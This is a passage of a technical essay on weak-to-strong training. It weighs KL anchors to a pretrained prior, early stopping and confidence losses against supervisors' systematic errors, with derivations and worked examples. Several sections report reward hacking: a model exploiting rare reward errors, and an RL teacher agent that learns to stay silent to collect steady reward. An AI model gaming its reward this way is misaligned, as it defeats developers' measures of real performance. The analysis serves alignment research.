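A fixed anchor might have done better here. The researchers could have computed the student's prior on the original question, without the added sentence, so that it contained no trace of the label. The experiment did not include such an anchor, and it is also an extreme case, because real supervisors do not write their answers into every question. But a model that can predict a supervisor's opinion from the question alone does not need the added sentence, so researchers would have nothing to remove.

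### How the prior depends on the prompt

People who think the pretrained model has the better answer can reply that a false answer to one prompt does not show that the model lacks the true one. Lin and colleagues' own results partly support this reply. They tested the largest GPT-3 model with six prompts, and the table shows the percentages of its answers that were true, that were informative, and that were both.

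| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Trivia questions with correct answers | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| No prompt besides the question | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| A blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| An online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Instructions to avoid myths and answer only if certain | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

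The parameters were the same throughout, yet the share of true answers ranged from 12.5% to 58.1%. After the conspiracy prompt, the model answered a question about the sweetener aspartame by listing diseases that included cancer and diabetes. After the instructions to avoid myths, it said that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will record, its term for the whole process that collects training text from the world. On this account, the model predicts what would come next if the camera had recorded the text in the prompt. The same question can therefore lead to different answers, depending on whether the surrounding text resembles a medical reference work or a conspiracy forum.

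A model's prior therefore depends on the prompt, so a developer who chooses the anchor's prompt also chooses which beliefs the penalty protects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 after one prompt and 0.7 after another, and that fine-tuning brings the student to 0.7. If the first prompt is the anchor, KL(prior ‖ student) is about 0.53, and the penalty pulls the student back towards the myth. If the second is the anchor, the divergence is zero and the penalty exerts no pull.

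The success of Internal Coherence Maximization on TruthfulQA also shows that a base model can give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Chat models can give wrong answers for reasons other than imitation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user intended to misuse the answer.

The GPT-3 results support the reply less well than the range of scores suggests. With every prompt except the conspiracy one, between 18% and 24% of answers were both true and informative. The instructions to avoid myths also told the model to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and much of their effect was to replace false answers with refusals. Even with these instructions, the model gave a false answer when asked how long LSD can stay in the spinal fluid. A prompt that only makes the model less sure of a myth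 would not supply the right answer, but it would still improve the anchor, because correct labels can overturn a prior near 0.5 more easily than one near 0.99.

The developer also has to find a good prompt without true labels to test it on. Asking for the truth may not be enough. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a developer can condition a model only on things that could appear in its data, not directly on facts. A prompt that asks for accurate answers selects the kind of text that follows such requests, and the people who wrote that text may be mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as another way of conditioning a model, so the same limit could apply to an anchored student.

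TruthfulQA cannot show how serious this limit is, because every question comes with a source for the correct answer. Somebody has already corrected each myth in writing, so a careful prompt can steer the model towards that correction. If everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, there is no corrected text to steer towards. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model must represent the world behind the text to predict the text well. If so, the truth might still be present in the model's activations, but a prior computed from its answers would not contain it.

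## The view that ordinary fine-tuning already stays close enough

Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. Burns and colleagues trained their students for one pass through the training examples on the chatbot comparisons, two on the language tasks and five on the chess puzzles. In almost every combination of task and model size, the student became more accurate than its supervisor, even though the loss had no term to keep it close to the base model. On this view, fine-tuning leaves most of the pretrained model intact, so an explicit anchor would add little.

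### Early stopping as an anchor

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. In the simplest form of training, the length of each step is the learning rate η times the length of the gradient, the vector that shows how the loss changes with each parameter. If no gradient is longer than G, then after T steps

distance from the base model ≤ η × T × G.

Halving the number of steps halves this limit. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, therefore restricts how far the student can move, even with no penalty added to the loss.

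The restriction helps only if the student learns the correct pattern before it learns the errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simplified network in which only the last layer trains. They break the teacher's predictions down into separate patterns, each of which the student learns at its own speed. After training for a time t, the student has learned a fraction

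1 − e^(−ψt)

of a pattern with speed ψ. Suppose the correct answers follow a pattern with speed 1 and the errors follow one with speed 0.01. (These speeds are invented.) At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the correct pattern and only 5% of the errors. At t = 500, it has learned at least 99% of both. If training never stops, the student ends up reproducing its teacher.

An explicit penalty on the squared distance from the starting point has a similar effect here. If the penalty's weight λ is suitably scaled, a student that trains to the end learns a fraction ψ/(ψ + λ) of each pattern. When λ = 0.2, the student learns 83% of the correct pattern and 5% of the errors. A developer who already stops at the right time would gain little from the penalty.

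Oliveira and Paquette also find a limit to what early stopping can achieve. On a scale where an untrained student has an error of 1, the student's error cannot fall below the square of its teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. But their student starts with no knowledge, so it improves on its teacher only because it learns the teacher's errors slowly. The result does not depend on a pretrained prior or show that one would be correct.

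The number of weak labels can matter too, not only the length of training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), another theoretical paper, describes one regime in which the student improves on its teacher only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range. In another regime, more labels help, provided the student network is wide enough.

### Accuracy during training

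Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy against the true labels during training. On the chatbot comparisons, accuracy typically rose until the end when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so repeated examples cannot explain the decline. They seem to have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

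To measure the harm from training to the end, the researchers picked the point in each run where accuracy on the true labels was highest. Stopping there raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot comparisons and 15 on the language tasks. They call this "cheating" because it uses the true labels. The gains may also be slightly overstated, since the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance.

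A developer could instead stop training when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out examples. On the language tasks, stopping by the true labels did about 10 points better, so stopping by the weak labels gained only about 5 of the possible 15 points. The held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, so a student that is learning those errors will seem to be improving.

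Ordinary fine-tuning therefore leaves some overfitting for an anchor to remove. The auxiliary confidence loss removed part of it. For large gaps between student and supervisor, it cut the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training from 15 points to about 5. On the chatbot comparisons, though, overfitting was a small part of the problem. The PGR was only about 0.1 to begin with, so even ideal stopping left most of the performance gap unrecovered. An anchor that only prevented the late decline would also have left most of it.

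### Larger students copy fewer errors

Researchers can also look for imitation by measuring agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and its supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions, a student that is always right agrees with it on 60%. A student that agrees with it on 75% must be repeating its wrong answers on at least 15%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so their students were copying some errors.

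Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's errors, and their overall agreement with its labels fell with student size on all three kinds of task, including chess and the chatbot comparisons, where the researchers did not stop training early. They suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. If so, there is less copying for an anchor to prevent. This could explain why they found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, two standard forms of regularization. In a footnote, they add that regularization could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

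On a yes-or-no question, however, a student that disagrees with a wrong label has given the right answer. The trend may only mean that larger models have learned more of the right answers. It does not show that they would avoid learning the errors with more examples or longer training.

### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained on 25 datasets: the 22 language datasets from the original study, a second version of one of them, and two others. All three models were almost perfect on four datasets, which left no gap to recover. The PGR was positive on the other 21. The researchers calculated it from a score for how reliably a model ranks true items above false ones, instead of from accuracy.

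They compare weak-to-strong training to Bayesian inference, in which accumulating evidence can override a prior belief. The weak labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the true one, but the pretrained student starts out favouring the true rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it favours the true rule by 1,000 to 1 and each mislabelled example halves those odds. After 5 examples, the odds are still about 31 to 1 for the true rule. After 10 they are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 against it. On this account, the prior keeps the student on the true rule only while the evidence is limited.

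EleutherAI tried to keep the student closer to its prior by having it relabel its own training data. The researchers trained Llama on the weak labels, used it to label the same examples again, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new labels. If the first student's labels were better than the supervisor's, a second student that copied them perfectly would do as well as the first, and one that failed to learn some of the remaining errors might do better. The researchers relabelled the data twice and found no consistent improvement. They also warn that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task.

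Their probe experiments and changes to the loss function brought no consistent gains either, although the confidence loss showed weak signs of helping. They conclude that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

But EleutherAI's default training already included three anchors: low-rank adaptation, early stopping based on held-out weak labels, and the confidence loss. The relabelling experiment tested whether adding a fourth would help. Its negative result is evidence that anchors have diminishing returns, but it does not show that anchors are unnecessary. EleutherAI also cautions that the results may not extend to larger models, where the original study found that the confidence loss helped much more.

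*Trust Functions* (2026) points to a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones. This gap doesn't necessarily refute the claim that plain training draws out nearly everything the student already knows, because the models trained on true labels may have learned something new from them. The performance gap recovered (PGR) does not distinguish knowledge the student failed to use from knowledge it never had.

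### Whether the correct pattern comes first

Early stopping works best if a model learns the general rule first and the exceptions later. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed this order in small language models trained from scratch. In one task, the models learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had random wrong answers. One of these might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

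The researchers checked the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for almost all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them. Stopping at step 4,000 would have avoided almost every error. But the labelling errors were rare and followed no pattern, and Du and colleagues note that models do not always learn in this order.

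*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a weak supervisor whose errors do follow a pattern. In its simplified version of image classification, each image contains easy clues, hard clues or both. A dog's face might be an easy clue and its tail a hard one. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it does no better than chance on images that have only hard ones. But it correctly labels most images that have both kinds, and the student can learn the hard clues from those.

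When data were plentiful, the student reached almost zero error on new images while still disagreeing with some of the weak labels. Training it further, until it fitted all of them, raised its error to nearly that of the weak model. With less data, early stopping was not always necessary, because the student could fit the wrong labels by memorizing irrelevant details of individual images. This did little harm on new images as long as the dataset was not too small. A developer with many weak labels may therefore need to stop early more than one with few.

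### Errors that are easy to learn

Relying on short fine-tuning makes sense only if the supervisor's errors are hard to learn. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

Burns and colleagues tested this by creating several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then began to overfit. When the errors were on the longest questions, which gave the student a simple rule to learn, it overfit much faster.

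Human errors also tend to have patterns. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied them in named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organizations in text. They assembled six flawed sets of labels for 5,885 sentences from news articles: one from experts, two from crowd workers, two from automatic methods and one from GPT-3.5. For comparison, they simulated errors that confused the categories about as often as each real set did, but fell on random words. In one sentence, the real labels marked "Swiss" as a location, an understandable mistake, while the simulated ones marked "Grand Prix".

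The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each set for 100 epochs. With simulated errors, the model's answers early in training matched the true labels better than the flawed ones it was training on. With real errors, its answers matched the flawed labels better from the start.

In a separate test, the researchers trained for 10 epochs and used the true test labels to choose the best epoch at which to stop. Averaged over the six flawed sets, this raised the model's score from 74.4 to 75.1 out of 100. Training only on the sentences whose labels were entirely correct raised it to 84.7, so ideal stopping achieved less than a tenth of that gain. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that methods based on early stopping have little potential against real errors. However, they compared only the ends of epochs, so they could have missed a brief peak during the first epoch, when accuracy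 peaked in some of the runs on chatbot comparisons.

If a student learns the errors as quickly as the correct answers, stopping training early will not separate them. A penalty on distance from the pretrained parameters has the same weakness, because it also favours whatever the student learns fastest. A KL penalty applies to the student's answers instead, so it can counter an error that is easy to learn, but only on questions where the prior was right.

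## Whether a KL penalty weighs prior and labels correctly

A KL penalty acts on the student's answers, so one can calculate which answer it favours on each question. For a yes-or-no question, let w, p and s be the probabilities that the weak label, the pretrained prior and the student give to "yes", and let λ be the weight of the penalty. The calculation assumes that the student can adjust s separately for each question and trains until the loss stops falling. Real students carry what they learn from one question to the next and usually stop sooner, so the penalty pulls them towards the calculated value of s, but they may never reach it.

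### Two kinds of average

One form of the penalty adds λ × KL(prior ‖ student) to the cross-entropy loss. Without the terms that do not contain s, the total is

−(w + λp) ln s − [(1 − w) + λ(1 − p)] ln(1 − s).

Its derivative with respect to s is zero when

(w + λp) / s = [(1 − w) + λ(1 − p)] / (1 − s).

The two numerators add up to 1 + λ, so the solution is

s = (w + λp) / (1 + λ).

The student learns to predict a weighted average of the label and the prior. Apart from a constant, the penalized loss equals 1 + λ times the cross-entropy with this average as the label, so this form of KL penalty is equivalent to a mixed target that uses the fixed prior.

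The formula gives the λ needed to protect an answer. In the knuckle-cracking example, the prior gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 0.9, and the supervisor's label was "yes". With a hard label and a λ of 1, the student gives "no" a probability of only 0.45, so its answer changes. To keep an answer to which the prior gave probability c, λ must exceed 1/(2c − 1), which is 1.25 when c is 0.9 and 5 when c is 0.6. If λ is 1 or less, a hard label for the other answer changes the student's answer even when c is almost 1. The same thresholds apply when the prior is wrong, so a λ of 1.5, which preserves the correct answer here, would also preserve the myth in the reversed example.

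The result changes if the student comes first in both divergences, so that the loss is KL(student ‖ label) + λ × KL(student ‖ prior). The derivative of KL(student ‖ label) with respect to s is

ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(w / (1 − w)),

which is the student's log-odds minus the label's. The derivative of KL(student ‖ prior) is the same with p in place of w. Setting the weighted sum to zero gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = [ ln(w / (1 − w)) + λ ln(p / (1 − p)) ] / (1 + λ).

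The student now averages log-odds instead of probabilities. This is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restates a lemma that covers both kinds of averaging. It applies to Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and squared error. The point with the smallest average divergence from a set of points is their ordinary mean if those points are the divergence's first argument. If they are the second argument, it is their mean on a transformed scale, which is logarithmic for KL divergence.

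Log-odds grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the geometric mean leans towards whichever source is closer to certainty. If the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.001, the label gives it 0.9 and λ is 1, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.09. A hard label has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it completely determines the geometric mean at any finite λ unless the developer softens the labels first.

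### Rewards and Bayes' rule

Developers use KL penalties most often in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to write texts that score highly. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, training with the penalty maximizes

Σ s(y) r(y) − λ Σ s(y) ln( s(y) / p(y) ),

where the sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities s(y) must add up to 1.

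*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. It adds a term μ(Σ s(y) − 1), in which the multiplier μ enforces the constraint, and sets the derivative with respect to each s(y) to zero:

r(y) − λ[ ln( s(y) / p(y) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0.

Since λ and μ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to ln s(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/λ + a constant, or

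s(y) = p(y) exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood of the evidence. They show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the student to this posterior. Without the penalty, the best student would write only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured what people want.

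But having the form of Bayes' rule does not make the result an update about what is true. After a weak label arrives, Bayes' rule says

P(y is true | label) ∝ p(y) × P(label | y is true).

The two expressions agree only if r(y)/λ equals ln P(label | y is true), up to a constant. When λ is 1, the reward must be the log-likelihood of the label, which is the log of the probability that this supervisor would give this label if y were the true answer. If the developer keeps that reward but raises λ to 2, the square root of the likelihood replaces the likelihood, and each label counts half as much as it should.

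Ordinary rewards do not have this meaning. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result to steer models that cannot be retrained, and its likelihood term is the probability of being optimal, meaning of earning high rewards. The posterior then describes what the model would write given that the text scores well. The limit Hubinger and colleagues place on conditioning applies here too, because a labeller's approval is only an observation and the approved answer may still be false.

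A developer can weigh a weak label correctly by estimating how often the supervisor errs. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. If its label is "no", the reward is ln 0.3 for "yes" and ln 0.7 for "no". The expected reward is then the negative of what Xu and colleagues call the reverse cross-entropy, −Σ s(y) ln w(y), with w = 0.3 for "yes". Training on the reverse cross-entropy plus KL(student ‖ prior), with λ at 1, therefore applies Bayes' rule exactly. The geometric-mean loss differs only by a term that rewards the student's entropy, or uncertainty. When λ is 1, this term halves the student's log-odds.

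### Averaging opinions or adding evidence

The table compares the three results for λ = 1 and a prior of 0.8 on "yes". For Bayes' rule, a label of 0.3 means a "no" from a supervisor who is right 70% of the time, and 0.7 means a "yes" from the same supervisor.

| Prior | Label | Average | Geometric mean | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

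The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "yes". Under Bayes' rule, a "no" label multiplies them by 3/7, giving 12 to 7, or a 0.63 probability of "yes". A "yes" label multiplies them by 7/3, giving 28 to 3, or 0.90.

When the prior and the label both favour "yes", either kind of average lowers the student's confidence from 0.8 to 0.75. Both averages treat the two numbers as estimates of the same probability and give a value between them. Bayes' rule treats the label as new evidence and adds it to the evidence already in the prior, so agreement makes the student more confident.

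The weight a label deserves depends on how often the supervisor and the student make the same errors. If the supervisor learned its answer from the same kind of text as the student, its agreement is weak evidence and 0.90 is too high. A soft label can also reflect the supervisor's own prior. If 70% of the answers in its training data were "yes", it might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a question it has no information about. That label contains no evidence, so the student should stay at 0.8.

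The three methods choose more similar answers than the table may suggest. When λ is 1 and there are two possible answers, all of them favour the answer backed by whichever source is further from 0.5. If the student fitted every question exactly, accuracy alone would therefore not distinguish them. They would still differ in the student's confidence and in what happens when it receives more than one label.

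### Repeated labels with the same error

Suppose ten people answer a question on which the prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Seven say "no" and three say "yes". The three "yes" labels cancel three of the "no" labels, leaving four, so Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × (3/7)⁴ for "yes", or a probability of 0.12. The ordinary average of the prior and the labels stays at 0.55, the same as with a single label of 0.3, because the developer applies the penalty to every training example and the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of labels. Evidence therefore never accumulates under this penalty, which wastes information if the labels really are independent.

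Systematic errors make labels dependent on one another. Suppose the student that correctly gives "no" a probability of 0.9 on the knuckle-cracking question sees ten people, each right 70% of the time, all say "yes". If the student counts these as ten separate pieces of evidence, the odds for "no" fall from 9 to 9 × (3/7)¹⁰, or about 0.002. But if all ten are repeating the same warning, so that anyone who knew the first answer could have predicted the other nine, those nine add no evidence. The odds should then fall only to 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, which leaves the probability of "no" at 0.79.

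Multiplying the likelihoods is a mistake here because it is valid only if the labellers' errors are independent given the true answer. The same problem arises across a dataset when a supervisor applies one mistaken rule to a thousand questions and the student becomes almost certain of the rule. The student has correctly inferred how the supervisor labels, but to infer the true answers it would need a likelihood that allows for shared errors. Learned models of label error try to provide one.

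Adding supervisors reduces only the part of the error they do not share. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a weak model on separate portions of data and combined their answers with a geometric mean. On Amazon product reviews, students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students trained on one copy's labels. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, the part of the error that changes between training runs. The much larger bias, which all the runs share, made up most of the loss.

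### Reverse KL towards the weak labels

Research on weak-to-strong training often compares forward KL divergence, which puts the target first and the student second, with reverse KL, which puts the student first. The target can be the weak label or the pretrained prior, so these comparisons are not necessarily evidence about anchoring. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* uses the weak label as the target, and its loss has no term that refers to the student's earlier predictions.

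The paper argues that forward KL makes the student match all the supervisor's probabilities, including unreliable small ones, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on answers the supervisor is confident about. Its experiments trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to judge which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples for each task. Reverse KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

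These tasks had only two possible answers, so both orders of the divergence have the same minimum, at s = w. The advantage must therefore come from how the student moves toward the labels during training, or from its inability to fit them all. The paper also proves that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the size of their disagreement. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that this layer could express the true answers perfectly, which means it assumes good pretraining. The paper warns that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

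Later results from an overlapping group of researchers are more mixed. Xu and colleagues compared standard and reverse cross-entropy on six pairs of models for each of the same two tasks. On helpfulness, where accuracy was between 66% and 71%, reverse cross-entropy did better for every pair. On harmlessness, where accuracy was above 92%, it did worse for five of the six, including all three pairs of the larger Qwen models, with accuracy up to 1.1 percentage points lower. Losses that combined the two did best throughout.

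Xu and colleagues also moved the labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer each one favoured. Standard cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy, but reverse cross-entropy worked well even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5. By itself, the reverse loss is lowest when the student is certain of the answer the label favours, whether the label is 0.51 or 0.99. This was harmless in the experiment because the weakened labels were as accurate as the originals. But when a label of 0.51 reflects real uncertainty, it is hardly any evidence, so under Bayes' rule the student should barely move from its prior, whereas the reverse loss pushes it towards certainty.

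*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) widens the comparison to six divergences and adds noise to the data at five levels, from 0.1 to 0.5. Forward KL gave the same results as cross-entropy, as expected. At the highest noise level, training on weak labels could make students perform worse than random guessing. All six divergences measure the student's distance from the weak label, so the experiment does not show whether an anchor to the prior would have prevented this.

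### Errors that a small divergence allows

A small KL divergence means the student's behaviour has changed little on average, but rare, serious changes are still possible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that is the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare.

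Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of the base model's texts mistakenly receives a reward of 10,000. If the fine-tuned model learns to write such texts once in every thousand attempts, its average reward rises by about 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.006, and the quality of the other 99.9% of its output is unchanged. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can exploit ever rarer and more extreme errors, which raises its average reward without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, the penalty works much better, and gradually relaxing it keeps improving the answers.

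Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although random text gave an ambiguous result for one model. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. If a chat model produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13, but the reward would increase by less than 0.03.

Heavy tails are a smaller worry for yes-or-no labels, because the log-probability of a soft label stays bounded as long as the label avoids 0 and 1. It is harder to ensure that errors are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true values follow a standard bell curve and errors affect only mediocre answers, those within one unit of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet an answer with a reward of 5 is nearly always a mediocre one with a large positive error.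 The typical answer is never more than one unit better than average, however high a reward the developer selects for. If the errors were the same size but independent, its true value would keep rising. A supervisor with systematic errors creates a similar problem, because its mistakes depend on what it is judging.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*: the anchor only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose those people never perform some action, and the base model gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the people to the base model is only about 0.01. If the student is identical to the base model, the divergence from the student to its anchor is zero, but the divergence from the student to the people is infinite. Pretraining on text can make the divergence from people to model small, but it doesn't guarantee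 that the divergence from model to people is small.

To show that this matters in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The openly available base model Mixtral played the pupil and also served as the anchor. The agent earned more reward the more positive the pupil's replies sounded. They capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats in one experiment and 20 in another (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned a steady half point. With 10, it was silent much of the time.

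A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from how real teachers behave than from how the model predicts they behave. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's own conversations above those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

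They explain this with a theorem about an idealized predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to behaviour it has no examples of, and it gives more to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then find the simple behaviour that scores well. They propose an anchor that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the people, and that triggers a request for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build one.

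Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty explains why this kind of training works, since maximizing reward alone degrades a model's writing. Kwa and colleagues' argument implies that the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not reliably limit the effect of errors in the reward. They can both be right, because the penalty helps preserve the base model's fluent and varied text but is much less dependable for filtering out mistakes.

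### A penalty compared with early stopping

On a single yes-or-no question, early stopping can produce any result that the penalty can. Without a penalty, the student's probability moves steadily from p towards w, passing through every weighted average of the two. Each value of λ therefore corresponds to some stopping time. The two methods give different results only when the student learns many questions at once. Early stopping moves the student furthest on the patterns it learns fastest, while the penalty moves each answer the same fraction of the way from its own prior to its label, regardless of how quickly the student could learn it.

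Work on reward models suggests that distance from the starting model alone accounts for much of the effect. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that trained a model on an imperfect reward and measured its true performance with a separate "real" reward. As the model diverged from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. If performance depends mainly on this divergence, using a penalty to hold the model at a certain distance should give similar results to stopping training at that distance.

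A fixed penalty may also fail to keep the model close to the pretrained one. When Cohen and colleagues tried one, it no longer restrained the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They used a strict limit on the total divergence instead.

No published experiment appears to have tested a KL anchor directly in weak-to-strong training, by fine-tuning the same student on weak labels with and without a penalty for departing from its pretrained predictions. The nearest evidence concerns the auxiliary confidence loss, which uses the student's current predictions instead of its pretrained ones. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, this loss beat plain cross-entropy on helpfulness for all six model pairs, by up to 1.7 points, but did slightly worse on harmlessness for five of the six. This would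 make sense if relying less on the labels helps mainly when they are poor, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

### Setting the weight without true labels

Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on settings such as λ. For hard yes-or-no labels, though, it does suggest a value. Suppose the supervisor is right with probability a, its errors are independent of the student's, and the prior is calibrated, so that answers to which it gives 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then says that the student should keep its own answer whenever its confidence exceeds a. The ordinary average keeps an answer when its confidence exceeds (1 + λ)/(2λ). The two thresholds coincide if

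λ = 1 / (2a − 1),

which is 2.5 for a supervisor who is right 70% of the time and 1.25 for one who is right 90% of the time.

A developer can estimate the supervisors' accuracy, a, from how often they agree. Two people who err independently give the same answer with probability a² + (1 − a)². Korbak and colleagues cite a study in which people who compared texts agreed 68% of the time. If each comparison had a correct answer, this would imply an accuracy of 80% and a λ of about 1.7. But people who share a misconception also agree, so they look more accurate than they are and the formula sets λ too low. The labels then get too much weight on the questions where an anchor might have helped.

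Held-out weak labels are as misleading for choosing λ as they are for early stopping. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, a developer who looks for the λ that trains the best predictor of new weak labels will tend to choose a value near zero.

A developer can instead choose a target divergence and adjust λ to meet it. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often do this during training. For a yes-or-no question, reversing an answer from 0.9 to 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. A developer who suspects that the prior is confidently wrong on one question in ten could therefore allow an average of 0.18 nats per question, enough to reverse that many answers. The labels still determine which answers change. For written answers, Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence over the whole text instead of the average per token. In their experiments,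 longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence contained at least as large a share of empty replies, because most of the divergence from switching to silence occurred at the start.

A developer could also tune λ on similar questions with known answers, but the best value may not carry over. When a hard label is correct but the prior probability of that answer is close to zero, the average can be no higher than about 1/(1 + λ), or 0.77 when λ is 0.3, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. In a written answer, the same limit applies to every word fragment that has a prior probability close to zero, and five of them in a row would have a combined probability of only about 0.27. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found that settings of 0.3 and above were too tight for teaching a model recent news.

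## Whether mixing weak labels with the model's own predictions beats either source

Adding a KL penalty with the pretrained prior as its first argument amounts to training on a weighted average of the weak label and that prior. A developer can compute this fixed target for every question before training begins, but it preserves the model's zero-shot mistakes along with its knowledge. Other methods mix the label with the student's current prediction, so the target changes as the student learns. The target can then incorporate what the student learns about the task, but it can also reinforce errors the student has just copied from the weak labels.

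A mixture should be compared with each of its sources. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong training has succeeded only if the student outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) does not measure this because it compares the student with its supervisor, so a student can have a positive PGR and still be less accurate than before fine-tuning.

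### The confidence loss

The best-known moving target is the auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the probability that the weak label gives to "yes" and s the student's current probability. The method turns s into a hard answer h, which is 1 if s is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy(w, s) + α × cross-entropy(h, s),

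where α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this is the same as

cross-entropy( (1 − α) w + α h, s ).

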